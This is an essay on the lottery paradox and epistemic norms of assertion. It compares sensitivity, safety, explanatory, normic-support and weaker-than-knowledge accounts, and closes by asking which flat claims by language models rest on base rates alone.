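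DeRose admits that it is "intuitively repugnant" to claim to know the score while conceding that, for all you know, you have the bad copy. Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick accepted consequences like this in their theories of knowledge. DeRose's claim is more modest because it only concerns when people seem to know. As his account predicts, people report the score without hesitation and then hesitate over whether they have the bad copy. That is a good defence of the account as psychology, but it doesn't show whether the people are right.

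Martin Smith raises a different problem in *What Else Justification Could Be*. Bob has a ticket in a local lottery with 100 tickets and another in a national lottery with a million. He watches the local draw on television, hears another number and says that he lost. In fact he won, but the announcer hallucinated and read the wrong number. Bob's belief isn't sensitive, since it is false and he holds it anyway. Yet it seems just as reasonable for him to say "I lost" as it would have been if the number he heard had really been drawn.

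DeRose could reply with his distinction between primary and secondary propriety. Bob didn't know that he had lost, but he had good reason to think that he would have heard his number if he had won, so we excuse him. Joan has no such excuse, because she can see that she would believe the same thing about a winning ticket. This reply is convincing for anyone who already accepts the distinction, but Smith wants an account on which Bob did nothing wrong.

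### Safety

A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false when formed in the same way. Philosophers usually explain "easily" in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone. Close worlds differ only slightly from the actual one. Joan's belief is unsafe however many tickets there are, because in a close world the balls tumble slightly differently, the ticket wins, and she still believes that it lost.

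Sensitivity depends on what you would believe if the claim were false, even if that would take a very different world, whereas safety depends only on close worlds. Safety therefore allows you to know, for instance, that you aren't dreaming up your whole life, as long as a world where you are is remote. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* counts it as a major advantage that safety allows such knowledge while keeping the closure principle.

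Timothy Williamson, Ernest Sosa and Duncan Pritchard have each defended a version of safety, and Pritchard has also applied it to generative AI. Ochoa Echeverria notes that Pritchard had to change his version because of lotteries. He had required a belief to be true in most close worlds, but a ticket in a big lottery loses in nearly all of them, so Joan's belief would have passed. He then added that the belief must be true in all the very close worlds.

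Joan clearly fails the safety condition, but it is less clear that Peter passes it. A typesetter's slip is a small change, just as drawing a different ball is, and the newspaper in DeRose's example has made such slips several times. Defenders can say that a misprint has to get past editors and proofreaders, whereas nothing prevents a different ball from being drawn. This is reasonable for a careful newspaper, but if we keep adjusting what counts as a close possibility until Peter passes and Joan fails, safety no longer explains the difference between them.

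Ochoa Echeverria argues from the opposite kind of case, a lottery whose result could not easily have been different. In the Intergalactic Lottery, each ticket number has one digit for every planet in a vast federation, and each planet selects its digit of the winning number by an enormous process that takes nearly 5,000 years. One planet grows fungus on platforms of 16,000 square kilometres until a patch happens to look like a digit. Annie correctly concludes from the odds that her ticket isn't the winner. Her number differs from the winning one in every digit, so she could have won only if every planet's process had turned out differently. That makes her belief safe, but like Joan, she doesn't seem to know that she lost.

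Ochoa Echeverria argues that if we count a world in which Annie won as close, despite how different it is, we must deny that she knows where her ticket is. In the example, Annie has hidden her ticket in a secret drawer, next to a box of forged copies that she plans to sell. Her boyfriend might have found the drawer and swapped the real ticket for a copy, but he didn't, and she knows where her ticket is. A world in which he made the swap is far closer than one in which she won, so if we count the winning world as close, we must count the world with the swap as close too.

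Another reply is that Annie could easily have used the same reasoning about a different ticket and been wrong. Ochoa Echeverria therefore changes the story so that an algorithm fixed the ticket numbers from people's genetic codes long ago and families inherit them, which means Annie could not easily have had a very different ticket. If the objection is extended to what other people might have believed, the story can give the winning ticket to an infant who can't reason about odds.

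A defender of safety might do better to question how we measure closeness. A few spores landing elsewhere thousands of years ago might have produced a different digit, and on many planets this could easily have happened. But in Annie's case it would have to happen on all of them, so this reply works better for tickets that nearly matched the winner. The example is far-fetched, as Ochoa Echeverria acknowledges, but it still suggests that Joan's problem isn't only that another ball could easily have come out.

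### Explaining the evidence

Harman proposed that Peter can infer the result because it best explains what he reads. The newspaper lists the Bulls as winners because they won. Joan can't make this kind of inference, because the ticket's losing doesn't explain anything in her evidence. There would have been a million tickets and one winner whether or not this ticket lost.

DeRose objects that we can know things that don't explain our evidence. If you read in your newspaper that the Bulls won and then see your neighbour pick up his copy, you can say flatly that his copy has the same result, even though what is in his copy doesn't explain what is in yours.

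The obvious repair is to allow a common explanation, since the Bulls' victory accounts for both copies. DeRose thinks such repairs bring Harman's account closer to his own. Claims about the future need another repair. Nelkin's arrival in Munich next month can't explain why she has a booking today, so we have to let the booking explain the arrival instead.

This second repair may not exclude Joan's case. If the friend asks why his ticket lost, "There were a million tickets and only one could win" sounds like an explanation. Harman's defenders can answer that the same facts were true of the winning ticket, so they don't explain why this one lost. That seems right to many people, but others think a high probability can explain an outcome, so Joan's case depends on a broader dispute about explanation. The approach still has supporters. *Normalcy, Understanding and the Problem of Statistical Evidence*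 (2019) argues that an explanation-based account of justification handles statistical evidence better than Smith's does.

### Normic support

Smith also appeals to explanation, but he asks what we would need to explain if the belief turned out to be false. In his example, he has set his computer to choose its background colour at random when he turns it on, with a one in a million chance of red and blue otherwise. He turns it on and goes into the next room. Bruce, who knows nothing about this, walks in and sees a blue screen.

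Smith is less likely than Bruce to be wrong in thinking that the screen is blue. But if Bruce is wrong, something must explain his mistake, such as a hallucination or a coloured light shining on the screen. Smith could be wrong simply because the computer picked the one red value, which needs no more explanation than its picking any other value.

Evidence normically supports a claim if it would be less normal for the evidence to be true and the claim false than for both to be true. A situation is less normal in this sense if it needs more explanation, even if it happens more often. If roadworks delay Tim day after day but he would otherwise always be home by six, we can still say that he normally gets home by six. Smith proposes that nobody is justified in believing a claim without normic support, however probable the claim is.

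On this view, Joan lacks justification as well as knowledge. Bob, who heard the wrong number on television, was justified in saying that he had lost, because only a misreading or a hallucination could explain his having won. Smith concludes that lottery cases do little to support the knowledge norm, because a norm requiring only justification would also forbid Joan's remark.

Hawthorne worries that some everyday knowledge may rest on nothing better than excellent statistical grounds, such as our knowledge that a healthy friend won't have a fatal heart attack this week. Smith argues that a healthy person's sudden death would call for a special explanation, whereas a lottery win wouldn't. Adler similarly thinks that we already have background reasons for expecting the friend to stay well, and that we hesitate only because someone has mentioned heart attacks. Smith accepts that some everyday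 beliefs may turn out to ignore possibilities that are merely unlikely, and he thinks we should add "probably" to those beliefs.

But our sense of what needs explaining isn't always reliable. Suppose Sue buys one ticket every year in a lottery with 100 tickets. Her chance of winning fifty years running is one in 10^100, the same as for a single ticket in a lottery with 10^100 tickets. Many people think they can know that Sue won't win fifty times running, but not that the single ticket will lose. Smith attributes this to a bias that makes it hard for people to accept that a striking pattern could arise by chance. He may be right, but then he is correcting our reaction to Sue's case while relying on our reaction to the single ticket.

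### When small risks add up

The accounts also differ over what happens when someone makes many claims. Suppose that each score in Peter's paper has a 0.0001 chance of being wrong, and that the errors are independent. The probability that n scores are all right is 0.9999 multiplied by itself n times:

| Number of scores | Probability that all are right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9999 |
| 100 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 0.905 |
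| 10,000 | 0.368 |
| 50,000 | 0.007 |

If Peter knows each of 10,000 scores, he can deduce that the whole list is right. He would then seem to know this too, since careful deduction from what we know is a standard way to learn more. But the list has only a 37% chance of being right. So it seems we must either deny that he knew the individual scores or, as Kyburg did for rational acceptance, reject the step that combines them.

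Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, argues that we don't have to choose, because knowledge depends on safety and safety doesn't work like probability. If each of 10,000 scores is right in every close world, then all of them are right together in every close world. The combined claim is therefore as safe as its parts, although it is much less probable. Joan can't use this reasoning to conclude that every ticket lost, because each ticket wins in some close world and so she has no safe beliefs to combine.

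Williamson accepts the consequence that people can, in extreme cases, know something objectively improbable. Since knowledge requires truth, Peter can know that the list is right only if it contains no errors, as about 37 in 100 such lists will. Even then, if he knew the figures, he would sound rash saying "Every score here is right." Anyone who thinks he shouldn't say it has a reason to doubt either that safety is enough for knowledge or that knowledge is enough for assertion.

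Evidence that normically supports each of several claims also normically supports their conjunction. Smith imagines inviting fifty people to dinner, who have all said they will come. If each is 90% likely to turn up, independently of the others, the chance that all fifty will is about one in 200. But any absence would need an explanation, such as a cold or a car accident, so his evidence normically supports the claim that everyone will come. He considers adding a minimum probability to his account, which would block this result, but he also takes seriously the view that he could be justified in believing that everyone will come.

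Rejecting the step that combines claims may not remove the problem. Lasonen-Aarnio (2008) argues that even deduction from a single premise carries risk, and that the strongest argument against combining many premises would also count against deducing anything from one.

### The five accounts compared

Courts face a similar puzzle. Blome-Tillmann's *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox* describes a rodeo where the organisers count 1,000 people in the seats but only 300 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and they sue John, whom a photograph shows in the crowd, for getting in without paying. The probability that he didn't pay is 70%, and a civil claim is supposed to need only more than 50%, but courts routinely reject such claims. The organisers would win if a police officer testified to seeing John climb the fence, although Blome-Tillmann puts the probability in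 that case at roughly 70% too.

Raising the percentage doesn't seem to help. In *Between Probability and Certainty*, Smith imagines a concert attended by 100 people, including Joe, for which the organisers sold only one ticket. Smith thinks most of us would still be reluctant to tell Joe's family or employer that he was a gatecrasher.

The table shows whether each account permits the flat claim. The "usual reaction" column follows DeRose and Blome-Tillmann, and the column for relevant alternatives uses Cohen's version.

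| Case and claim | Usual reaction | Relevant alternatives | Sensitivity | Safety | Explanation | Normic support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lottery: "Your ticket lost" | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Newspaper: "The Bulls won" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a misprint wasn't a close possibility | Yes | Yes |
| Newspaper lottery: "The Bulls won" | Yes | Yes, unless the bad copy is salient | Yes | Depends on the version | Yes | No |
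| Lottery that probably has no winner: "Your ticket lost" | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Gatecrasher: "John didn't pay" | No | No | Depends on John | Depends on John and on the version | No | No |

In the newspaper lottery, whether your belief that the Bulls won is safe depends on which beliefs we count. You could easily have picked up the reversed copy, but then you would have believed that the Knicks won. You would have falsely believed that the Bulls won only if you had picked up that copy and the Bulls had also lost. Your belief is therefore probably safe if safety concerns only the claim you actually made, but unsafe if it concerns anything you might have believed by reading the paper.

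Normic support gives the wrong answer here, or at least an unpopular one. Some reader had to get the reversed copy, and no special explanation is needed if it was you, so the Bulls could have lost without anything abnormal happening. Backes objects more generally, in *Normalcy, justification, and the easy-defeat problem*, that on such views seemingly insignificant evidence can destroy a justification. Smith could insist that readers of this newspaper should say "probably", but then a change that made the newspaper more accurate would have left them less entitled to repeat its reports.

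The gatecrasher case is a problem for sensitivity. If John would have paid had he not sneaked in, the organisers would still have accused him, so their belief is insensitive. But if he would never pay to see a rodeo, he would have stayed at home and nobody would have accused him, so their belief is sensitive. The organisers' evidence is no better in the second case, and they can't tell which case they are in. Safety has the same problem if we consider only what might have happened to John.

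*Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law* (2015) offers counterexamples to the sensitivity account and adds that the account rules out wrongful convictions in which no one is at fault. A false belief is never sensitive, so a court that convicted an innocent person would have broken the standard however good the evidence looked.

Blome-Tillmann mainly targets normic support. He points out that exceptions to a statistic sometimes do call for explanation. Climate change threatens 98% of insects but not the bark beetle, and we want to know why. He then imagines a bullfight where 300 of the 1,000 spectators paid and protesters left flyers claiming responsibility for the gatecrashing. The organisers sue Luis, a 22-year-old political science student, because people of his age and education overwhelmingly disapprove of bullfighting. If Luis had paid, we would want to know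 why he was there, so the evidence normically supports the claim that he gatecrashed. But it would clearly be wrong to find against him on that basis.

This example depends largely on the flyers, which aren't statistics. The bark beetle example is harder to explain away. Silva, in *Legal Standards of Proof*, accepts that merely statistical evidence can sometimes provide normic support but argues that normic support can still solve the legal puzzle.

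The beetle case may also help explain Turri's results about Janice's beret and her lottery ticket. Like the beetle, a French beret without lidinium would be an exception that needs explaining, while a winning ticket wouldn't be.

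## The case for norms weaker than knowledge

Several philosophers agree that Joan shouldn't tell her friend flatly that his ticket lost, but deny that her lack of knowledge is the reason. Some add that she could say the same thing in a different conversation without doing anything wrong.

Objections to the knowledge norm usually start with false assertions made on good grounds. Suppose Peter reads a misprinted number and says that a lottery ticket lost. Few people think he should have kept quiet. In *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, Graham (2023) asks which rule people actually enforce on one another, and concludes that it doesn't require knowledge or even truth. Williamson answers that Peter broke the knowledge norm but has an excuse. In *Hawthorne's Lottery Puzzle and the Nature of Belief*, Hill and Schechter object that this makes assertion needlessly complicated, because speakers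 would need a strict rule, a convention about excuses and some way of judging how serious each breach is, while a rule requiring only justified belief would be simpler.

Simplicity isn't enough to decide between the rules, because people combine strict rules with excuses in other areas. A driver who speeds because of a faulty speedometer still breaks the law, but we may excuse him. A weaker rule also has to explain what is wrong with Joan's remark.

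### A rule about relevance

Hill and Schechter think that you can know that a ticket in a fair lottery of ten million will lose, if it does lose. They reject Hawthorne's parity reasoning because it joins many claims and so adds up their risks. They suggest that the joining step seems sound because we usually think of short arguments from nearly certain premises. If two premises each have a probability of 0.98, anything that follows from them has a probability of at least 0.96. We then wrongly assume that the step is just as good for a thousand premises.

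It sounds contradictory to say of a lottery ticket, "I know it will lose, but there's a chance it will win." Some philosophers reply that "chance" has two meanings. It can mean that what you know leaves open the possibility of winning, which would contradict your knowing that the ticket will lose. It can also mean only that the probability of winning isn't zero, and they think this is compatible with knowledge.

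They also deny that people always avoid lottery assertions. In one example, Dan is working out whether he can afford a sailboat and wonders whether to factor in his lottery ticket. His friend Jerry tells him to get serious: "We both know that you're not going to win the lottery." Jerry's advice seems perfectly good.

Carol, by contrast, shouldn't tell her friend Mary that Mary's lottery ticket will lose, because Mary is deciding whether to keep it or sell it for a penny. If the lottery has ten million tickets and a prize of $5 million, keeping the ticket is worth 50 cents on average, fifty times what Mary would get by selling it. But if Mary treats her chance of winning as zero, she will sell. Dan can safely treat his chance as zero, because including it would make almost no difference to whether he can afford the boat.

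Hill and Schechter explain the difference with a principle in the spirit of Paul Grice's work on what speakers convey beyond the literal meaning of their words. Someone who makes an assertion suggests that it is more relevant to the hearer's needs than anything else she has good reason to believe. Mary needs to take her small chance of winning into account, so Carol would mislead her by saying only that the ticket will lose. The principle doesn't mention knowledge, and Carol may even know that the ticket will lose.

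This explanation handles Peter's case surprisingly well. Suppose the draw is over, his paper misprints one winning number in 10,000, and the number it printed isn't Mary's. She has won only if the paper is wrong and her number came up, and the probability of that is about one in 100 billion. Keeping the ticket is now worth about a two-hundredth of a cent, so she should take the penny, and Peter can simply tell her that it lost.

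The explanation is most convincing when the hearer doesn't know the odds. If Mary found the ticket in a coat pocket and knows nothing about the lottery, Carol's flat statement would lead her to sell it without the figures that might have stopped her. But if Mary already knows the odds and the prize, telling her that she has a one in ten million chance gives her no new information, so it is harder to see why she needs to hear it. Hill and Schechter can answer that she should still base her decision on the odds, and that saying "It will lose" encourages her to ignore them.

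That answer works only when someone has a decision to make. In Dudman's urn example and DeRose's phone book example, nobody has anything to gain or lose, so the small chance doesn't affect what anyone should do. Yet the flat claim still seems wrong.

A hearer who knows the odds might instead assume that Carol has inside information, since otherwise she would be telling Mary something Mary could have worked out for herself. This is another conversational explanation, but it doesn't easily explain why "Your ticket lost, though I haven't seen the result" still sounds odd when the second half removes any suggestion of inside information.

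Defenders of the knowledge norm also have to explain Jerry's assertion. Williamson allows that people can say "Come off it, your ticket didn't win" in a jocular tone, which signals that they aren't flatly asserting it. But Jerry isn't joking, since he wants Dan to leave the prize out of his budget. A better reply is that Jerry claims to know what he asserts, as the knowledge norm would lead us to expect. His remark is a counterexample to the view that nobody can know a lottery proposition, and perhaps not to the norm itself. But a defender who accepts that Jerry knows has to explain why Joan doesn't.

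### Justification instead of knowledge

Kvanvig (2009), in *Assertion, Knowledge, and Lotteries*, argues that if proper assertion has an epistemic requirement, it is justification, not knowledge. On this view, Peter needs no excuse for repeating a misprint, because he was justified in believing it. Joan's case is harder for the view to handle, because most people in the lottery experiments thought that beliefs like hers were justified too.

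A principle that Kvanvig uses for another puzzle, Moore's paradox, suggests an answer. The paradox concerns sentences like "It's raining, but I don't know that it's raining," which could easily be true but sound absurd to assert. The knowledge norm explains why. To know the whole sentence, you would have to know that it's raining and know that you don't know it, which is impossible.

According to *Two accounts of assertion* (Smith 2022), Kvanvig explains what is wrong with Moore's sentence by holding that anyone justified in believing something is also justified in believing that they know it. If so, nobody could be justified in believing both halves of the sentence. The same principle would rule out Joan's remark. She can see that she doesn't know the ticket lost, so she isn't justified in believing that she knows it, and therefore isn't justified in believing that it lost.

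Smith prefers the weaker principle that if you are justified in believing that you don't know something, you aren't justified in believing it. Someone can justifiably believe that it's raining without having formed any belief about whether she knows it. That is a counterexample to Kvanvig's principle, at least on one reading, but not to Smith's. Joan is justified in believing that she doesn't know, so Smith's principle also implies that her belief isn't justified.

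A justification norm can forbid lottery assertions in this way without turning into a knowledge norm. If the newspaper has misprinted the winning number, Peter doesn't know that the ticket lost, but he has no reason to suspect a misprint. The justification norm therefore permits him to say that the ticket lost, while the knowledge norm forbids it. Both norms forbid Joan's assertion because she lacks knowledge and can tell that she lacks it.

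Smith supports the principle by comparing justified belief and knowledge to two goals in a race. A runner may want to finish in the fastest time she can, or to win in the fastest time she can. She might achieve the first without the second, but she has to do exactly the same things to pursue either goal. Smith thinks that you can likewise end up with a justified belief that isn't knowledge, but you can't aim for justified belief without aiming for knowledge.

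He gives an example from Roderick Chisholm. A man sees a dog disguised as a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the meadow. There is one, hidden behind a hill. His belief is justified and true, but it isn't knowledge. The man couldn't have put himself in this position deliberately, because if he had disguised the dog and hidden the sheep, he would have known that a sheep was there. Joan's position is easy to arrange, since anyone can think about the odds and avoid learning the results. If her belief were justified, she could therefore aim for justification while knowing that she would fall short of knowledge.

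Smith also answers Williamson's argument that, if assertion didn't require knowledge, a speaker asked "Do you know that?" could reply "No" and still be entitled to the claim. Smith replies that admitting you don't know destroys your justification. Suppose a speaker says that a couch is red because it looks red. If a friend tells him that a red light is shining on it, he loses his justification, though he wouldn't if he had read the colour in a catalogue. "You don't know that" removes his justification whatever his grounds were, provided that he has reason to accept it.

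A defender of the knowledge norm may object that Smith's norm relies heavily on knowledge while denying that knowledge is the norm of assertion. Smith accepts that knowledge has an important role, but his norm still permits false assertions that the knowledge norm forbids. Joan's belief is a more serious problem for him. Many people think it is rational to believe that a ticket lost even without knowing that it did, and they will regard lotteries as a counterexample to Smith's comparison with the race. Hill and Schechter, for example, accept that Carol has excellent reason to believe that Mary's ticket will lose, so they need a separate rule about relevance.

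### Assertion as a best guess

Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, go much further. They hold that people should say what they believe, and that a belief can be quite tentative. They offer examples like these:

- Miriam has one of the 2,000 tickets in a lottery and says that she has entered it instead of saving for retirement. Lucy replies, "You're not going to win the lottery!" The probability that Miriam will lose is 0.9995.
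- Liam thinks there is a 55% chance that John will bring Indian food for dinner, a 25% chance of Chinese, 15% of Thai and 5% of Italian. When Mark asks what John will bring, Liam says, "He'll bring Indian."
- A host has 98 acceptances for a gala, and each guest is 99% likely to come, independently of the others. Someone asks how many guests there will be, and the host says, "Ninety-eight." The chance that all of them will come is only 37%.
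- Claire has 500 of the 2,000 tickets in a lottery, and 1,500 coworkers have one each. When Lucy asks who Jill thinks will win, Jill says, "It'll be Claire." She is probably wrong, since Claire has only a 25% chance.

Graham Oppy had already used predictions and lotteries in 2007 to argue that assertion requires only belief, in a sense weaker than knowledge or certainty. As Mandelkern and Dorst describe it, his version didn't cover claims, like Jill's, that are more likely false than true.

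On their account, a speaker has to balance accuracy against informativeness. Liam could be certain of being right by saying that John will bring something for dinner, but that wouldn't help Mark much. "Indian or Chinese" has an 80% chance of being right. "Indian" has only a 55% chance but answers the question completely. How much accuracy to give up depends on the conversation, and people can negotiate this as they talk. A witness under oath should give up very little, while someone asking a shop assistant where to find the squash just wants a useful pointer.

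A common objection is that these examples are predictions or guesses, which have their own rules, rather than assertions. Benton and Peter van Elswyk defend a view of this kind. In *Assertion, Knowledge and Action*, Maitra and Weatherson describe it as close to orthodoxy that people shouldn't assert what they have merely guessed is true. Mandelkern and Dorst don't mind which acts we call assertions, but they think it would be circular to identify assertions by the stricter norm they are supposed to follow. They are interested in all declarative sentences that people use to communicate, and some of their examples are about the past, such as an argument over who won an election when the votes haven't been counted yet.

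Jill also doesn't seem to mean "I think it'll be Claire" with the first two words left unspoken. If she did, "Claire will win, but I don't know that she will" should sound as natural as "I think Claire will win, but I don't know that she will," but only the second sounds natural.

Liam's answer is probably the most important example, because Mark asked what John will bring, not what Liam thinks. It is also less clearly acceptable than Mandelkern and Dorst suggest. If Mark cooks rice to go with the curry and John arrives with a pizza, Mark could fairly complain that Liam should have said "probably".

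Defenders of the knowledge norm often appeal to the question "How do you know?", which assumes that the speaker does know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents their view that this question is rarely out of place after an assertion, and that a speaker who responds by moving to "I think" or "probably" is retreating from the original claim.

Mandelkern and Dorst answer with a longer exchange between Liam and Mark. Liam says he doesn't know what John will bring, Mark asks what he thinks, and Liam replies, "He'll get Indian." It would be ridiculous for Mark to ask how Liam knows. They also point out that "Do you know that?" and "Are you sure?" are ordinary responses to a flat claim, while "Do you think that?" sounds strange or hostile. This makes sense if every assertion requires belief but only some require knowledge. In some conversations people expect speakers to say only what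 they know, and they can set that standard by asking "How do you know?"

A similar example concerns Moore's sentences. A contestant on a game show says that he doesn't know when the Seven Years' War began, and the host tells him to guess. He may now say, "The war started in 1760." It started in 1756, but a wrong guess is still a legitimate answer. He can't say, "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did." If this sentence were wrong because it broke the knowledge norm, the guess alone should sound just as bad.

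Mandelkern and Dorst's tentative explanation is that people must act as if they were certain while making an assertion, even if they admit their doubts just before or after it. This also explains why "Miriam lost, but I wouldn't bet my life on it" sounds wrong, although few people would bet their lives on anything they say. They admit that they don't know why such a rule would exist. A defender of the knowledge norm might say that people act certain because hearers normally expect knowledge, but this wouldn't obviously explain why the contestant must still act certain after saying that he doesn't know.

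Their view easily explains why guesses are acceptable, but it has more trouble explaining why "Your ticket lost" would ever sound wrong. That claim is far more probable than "It'll be Claire" and completely answers a ticket holder who asks whether he lost. Giving more weight to accuracy wouldn't help, for the same reason that raising the threshold doesn't help the high-probability norm.

Their explanation of "I think" is more helpful. Suppose someone urgently needs to deposit a cheque and asks whether the bank is open. "I think it's open" suggests that the speaker doesn't know, while "It's open" leaves it possible that she does. The difference matters to the person asking, so a speaker who isn't sure should say "I think". The same explanation could apply to Joan. Her friend wants to know whether anyone has heard the result, and her flat answer allows him to suppose that she has. He wouldn't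 suppose this if he had asked her to guess.

But this explanation appeals to knowledge again, because it matters to the friend whether Joan knows. Mandelkern and Dorst can accept that, since they think some conversations call for knowledge and deny only that all assertions do.

### What the hearer needs

Hinchman (2013), in *Assertion, Sincerity, and Knowledge*, thinks the knowledge norm is mistaken because it bases the standard for assertion on the speaker's situation rather than the hearer's. In his view, the point of telling people something is to help them settle a question, so the speaker's evidence has to be good enough for the hearer's needs.

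Hinchman begins with a puzzle about sincerity. Sheila has a nut allergy, and Aaron merely dislikes the taste of nuts. They have split a muffin, and Aaron asks whether it has nuts in it. Sheila thinks it almost certainly doesn't, but a mistake could put her in hospital, so she hasn't concluded that it doesn't and won't eat it. She has no time to explain this because the doors of a subway car are about to close. Hinchman thinks she can properly tell Aaron that the muffin has no nuts, even though she doesn't believe it. If she kept quiet, he could complain that she had withheld something he needed when her evidence was good enough to tell him.

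The opposite can happen too. Siegfried has concluded that Ann's husband is having an affair, and he says so when gossiping with other people. When he speaks to Ann, he may realise that his evidence isn't good enough to tell her, because she has much more at stake. He needn't give up his belief.

We therefore have to give up one of two natural assumptions: that proper assertion requires sincerity, or that sincerity means saying only what you believe. Hinchman would rather give up the second. He thinks a sincere speaker tries to give hearers what they need, which isn't always a report of her own beliefs.

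His lottery examples apply this to Aiden, a man who is about to lose his house. Aiden has an hour to load his furniture onto a neighbour's van, but he hopes a lottery ticket will save him. Sally works at a television station and has overheard someone there call the winner "she". That isn't enough for Sally to settle the question for herself, but it may be enough for Aiden, since he would lose his furniture if he wrongly kept his hopes up. Sally is permitted to tell him that his ticket lost.

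Susan's only evidence is the odds. A man in the same situation could grant that he probably lost and still ask her why his ticket shouldn't be the winner. She would have no satisfactory answer, but Hinchman wouldn't blame her for trying to get the man to load his furniture.

Hinchman thinks Susan's claim is stranger than a mistake about what one hearer needs. With only the odds, she couldn't properly inform anyone that a particular ticket lost, and she can hardly fail to see this, so it is hard to understand how she could have settled the question in her own mind. This also explains what is wrong with saying "My ticket has lost!" to an empty room, where there is no hearer to mislead. Hinchman concludes that judgment requires something like knowledge, or more exactly, conclusive grounds. Assertion has a different requirement, because Sheila can inform Aaron of something she hasn't judged to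 be true.

A defender of the knowledge norm could say that Sheila had a good reason to break the rule, since the doors were closing. Hinchman considers this reply but thinks the complaint Aaron could make shows that she did nothing wrong as a speaker. A defender might also say that Aaron isn't entitled to an unqualified answer, since "I don't think so" takes no longer to say.

Hinchman's explanation of Susan's confusion has a gap. He points out that her reasoning, "It is very improbable that the ticket has won, so the ticket has lost," doesn't follow. But "The paper says the Bulls won, so the Bulls won" doesn't follow either, and Peter doesn't seem confused. Hinchman needs to explain why a newspaper can settle a question when long odds can't, perhaps by appealing to something such as sensitivity or normic support. Jerry's advice to Dan is also a problem, since Jerry seems to help Dan settle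 what he can afford using only the odds.

### One sentence in three conversations

The rival views are easiest to compare if we keep the sentence and the evidence the same. Suppose that a lottery has sold ten million tickets for a $5 million prize. The draw has taken place, but Joan hasn't heard the result, and neither has the ticket holder. She says "Your ticket lost" in three conversations:

- A man who bought a ticket is deciding whether to sell it for a penny.
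- A friend owes a colleague five dollars if his ticket lost, and he wants to settle the bet.
- A friend asks, "What's your guess?"

The table shows whether each view permits her to say it, assuming for the knowledge norm that she doesn't know.

| View | To the buyer | To settle the bet | As a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge norm | No | No | Only if a guess isn't an assertion |
| Hill and Schechter | No, because his small chance matters | Yes, unless he needs to know whether she has seen the result | Yes |
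| Kvanvig and Smith, using either principle | No | No | Only if a guess isn't an assertion |
| Mandelkern and Dorst | No, if he needs to know whether she has heard | No, for the same reason | Yes |
| Hinchman | No | No | Yes, if she is only supposing and not telling him |

The bet is the hardest case for Hill and Schechter. With only five dollars owed, the friend could safely ignore a one in ten million chance. But the colleagues knew the odds when they made the bet, and they agreed to wait for the draw anyway. If Joan announces that the ticket lost and then admits that she was going by the odds, they still have no result to settle the bet with. Hill and Schechter can say that the friend needs news of the draw most, but then the size of the stakes no longer explains why Joan's remark is wrong.

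When the friend asks for a guess, he doesn't expect her to have heard anything. She can say "It lost." If he asks how she knows, she can remind him that he asked for a guess.

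## Which claims by language models rest on frequencies alone

Language models learn from the frequencies of words in text, but this does not by itself make all their flat answers lottery assertions. "Statistical" can describe how a model learned, or it can describe the support for one particular answer, when nothing favours that answer except how often a feature occurs in some class. A model that learned statistically can still have better support than that for what it tells a user.

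A language model learns that Canberra is the capital of Australia from many sentences, but these are reports about Australia in particular, however often people repeat them. A base rate for capitals would be, for example, that in most countries the capital is the largest city. Someone who relied on that would wrongly answer "Sydney" for Australia but correctly answer "Paris" for France, so a correct answer alone doesn't show what kind of support it had.

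Most accounts of what long odds lack would distinguish the Canberra answer from Joan's remark. If Australia had kept Melbourne as its capital, people would have written that in atlases and newspapers, and a model trained on them would answer "Melbourne". Joan would have had the same odds even if the ticket had won. The fact that Canberra is the capital also helps explain the model's answer. Children learn multiplication tables by repetition too, but nobody thinks a child's "seven eights are fifty-six" rests on a base rate.

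Even if the model is right only because most things that people write thousands of times are true, its claim doesn't rest on a frequency alone. Peter, too, is right only if his newspaper usually is, but he still has a printed score for this game. An overall error rate may be a problem for both Peter and the model, but it doesn't turn a report about one case into a base rate.

Evidence about a particular case can still be bad. If a hundred websites copied a wrong birth year from one biography, a model that repeated it would be relying on evidence about that person, as in the case of Peter's misprint but on a larger scale.

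### Probability and kind of support

How probable a claim is and what kind of support it has are therefore separate questions:

| | Support about the particular case | Purely statistical support |
|---|---|---|
| High probability | "Canberra is the capital of Australia," learned from many reports of it | "Your ticket lost," said because of the odds |
| Low probability | A birth year taken from one of two records that disagree | A stranger's birthday, guessed from the calendar |

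Only claims in the top right cell are lottery assertions, which the high-probability norm permits and the knowledge norm is usually taken to forbid.

The guessed birthday is a different problem. If a model knows nothing about a woman and says she was born on 14 May, it has about a one in 365 chance of being right. The claim violates both the high-probability norm and the knowledge norm, so we can explain what is wrong with it without a theory of lotteries. Many of the false answers called hallucinations are like this, and Kalai and colleagues proved a theorem about such errors for facts that appear only once in the training text.

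Lottery assertions are harder to find because nearly all of them are true. A researcher who marks a model's answers right or wrong will mark most lottery assertions right.

Not every inference from a class is purely statistical, either. If a user asks whether a newly described species of parrot lays eggs, a model could correctly say yes even if no text in its training mentioned that species. But parrots lay eggs because of how their bodies work, so an exception would need explaining. The same may be true of Janice's French beret. A surname is different, because children usually inherit one wherever their parents live.

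### A birthplace inferred from a surname

Suppose that 97% of people with the surname Brekkestad were born in Norway. A user asks a model where Ingrid Brekkestad, a vet in a small town, was born. The model's training text contains nothing about her but plenty about other people with her surname. The model answers, "She was born in Norway."

This is a lottery assertion. If Ingrid had been born in Canada to Norwegian parents, the model would have given the same answer. It would also give that answer for each of 1,000 people called Brekkestad, and it would be wrong about 30 of them without any indication of which 30. Taking her first name into account might raise the probability to 99%, but the answer would still rest on frequencies, now in a smaller class, just as the claim that a ticket will lose still rests on the odds when a lottery has more tickets.

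If the user asks for a city, the claim may belong in the bottom right cell of the table. Suppose 25% of Brekkestads were born in Bergen and a smaller share in any other city. "Bergen" is then the model's best guess, but it is probably wrong.

Now suppose the model searches the web and finds a professional directory that gives Ingrid's birthplace as Toronto. The directory is wrong about 5% of birthplaces, and one in a hundred of its wrong entries says "Toronto". Half a percent of Brekkestads were really born there. If the directory covered 100,000 Brekkestads, it would say "Toronto" for:

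- 475 of the 500 who were born in Toronto
- about 49 of the 97,000 who were born in Norway
- about one of the 2,500 who were born somewhere else

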